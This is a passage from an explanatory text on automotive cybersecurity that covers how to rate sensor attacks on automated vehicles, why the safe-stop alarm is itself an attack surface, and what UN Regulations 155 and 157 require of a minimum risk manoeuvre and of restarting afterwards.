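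An attack's feasibility depends on the means used. Placing cardboard boxes beside a narrow lane requires none of the skill or equipment needed to track a moving car with a laser, so the boxes could receive a higher risk value even if both attacks immobilise the car. Scale is harder to assess if the engineer considers one car at a time. *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors* warned in 2015 that widespread use of fake obstacles would seriously disrupt traffic. The fleet stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan showed how quickly stationary cars accumulate, though no attack caused them.

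The analysis should also cover the safe stop. If engineers treat it only as a remedy, they will rate a collision as less likely after adding a sensitive alarm but overlook that an attacker can now stop the car by triggering that alarm. Listing the alarm as an asset with its own damage scenario shows both effects.

### What UN rules require of a safe stop

UN Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers to assess and manage cybersecurity risks, and many use ISO/SAE 21434 to show that they do. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers Level 3 automated lane-keeping systems, sets out the details of a safe stop. It originally applied at speeds up to 60 kilometres per hour, and an amendment raised the limit to 130.

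The regulation's term for a safe stop is *minimum risk manoeuvre*. The system normally prompts the driver to take over first and starts the manoeuvre if the driver has not responded after at least 10 seconds. After a severe failure, it may start at once. It switches on the hazard lights and is meant to slow down at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At that rate, a car needs about 35 metres and 4 seconds to stop from 60 kilometres per hour, and about 163 metres and 9 seconds from 130. Gentle braking gives following drivers time to react, which makes a false alarm less dangerous. Separate provisions allow harder braking when a collision is imminent.

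Under the regulation, the system should also deal with conditions that shorten its sensors' range, for instance by slowing down or handing control back to the driver. This is closer to the graduated response described above than to an immediate halt for every doubtful frame.

After the stop, the car must not move off again without manual input. In a Level 3 car, the driver can provide this within seconds, so a triggered stop is usually a brief nuisance. A robotaxi has no driver, so the same requirement would leave it in the lane until remote staff or a technician responded. UN negotiators have drafted a broader regulation that covers driverless vehicles. For these vehicles, the conditions for moving off again matter as much as those for stopping.
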